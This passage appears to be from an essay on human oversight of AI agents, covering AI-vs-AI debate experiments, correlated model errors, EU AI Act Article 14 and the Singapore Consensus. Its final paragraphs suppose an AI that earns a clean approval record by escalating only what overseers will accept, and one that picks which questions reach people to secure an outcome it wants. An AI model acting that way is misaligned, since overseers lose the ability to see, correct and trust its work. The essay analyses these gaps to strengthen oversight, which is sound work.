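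Debate is a more formal version of this rivalry. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs defend opposite answers, and each tries to expose a flaw in the other's case. They narrow the dispute to a point small enough for a person to judge. The debaters therefore choose what the judge examines, and the method relies on the honest debater's ability to steer the dispute towards a point where the false claim fails.

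In a small experiment from the same paper, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge received six pixels in both cases, so the whole gain came from having rivals choose them.

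In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit for human judges. Two models argued about a story that the judges couldn't read, and the judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. In both experiments, the researchers chose the question and assigned one debater to the true answer. Neither experiment tested whether a rival AI would notice a question that the first AI had left out.

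The biggest weakness of using a second AI as a rival is probably that it may omit the same questions as the first by accident. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A second model may therefore treat the same matters as routine. Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, and the laboratory can test the second model by removing known questions from the first AI's list and counting how many it puts back.

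A rival model also takes up the overseer's attention, since a model rewarded for objecting will find things to object to. The laboratory could limit it to five added questions a day, but the rival would then be setting the agenda too, because it would have to choose which questions matter most.

### What official texts require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to stop the system, and they should also be aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

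These powers are formal vetoes, and for most systems Article 14 doesn't address who selects the cases that a person sees. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the law determines which cases are escalated. An AI that divides up a laboratory's computing budget probably isn't a high-risk system.

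The 2026 Singapore Consensus isn't binding, but it addresses the question more directly. Its human oversight principle accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes. It calls for human decisions at defined points, which should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under a related principle on legibility, deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should decide which consequential decisions the system flags to users and at what threshold. People therefore choose the categories, but the text doesn't specify who decides whether a particular case belongs in one, or who checks the cases the agent doesn't flag.

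The oversight principle also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That could reward the wrong behaviour if reliability is judged by a clean record of approvals, because an AI can earn that record by escalating only what the overseer will accept. Results from random audits would be a safer basis for relaxing approval. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a wider limit. The controls they describe are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and don't cover agents that work exactly as their developers built them but pursue the wrong goals effectively. An AI that wants 80 percent and chooses its questions to get it would fall outside those controls.
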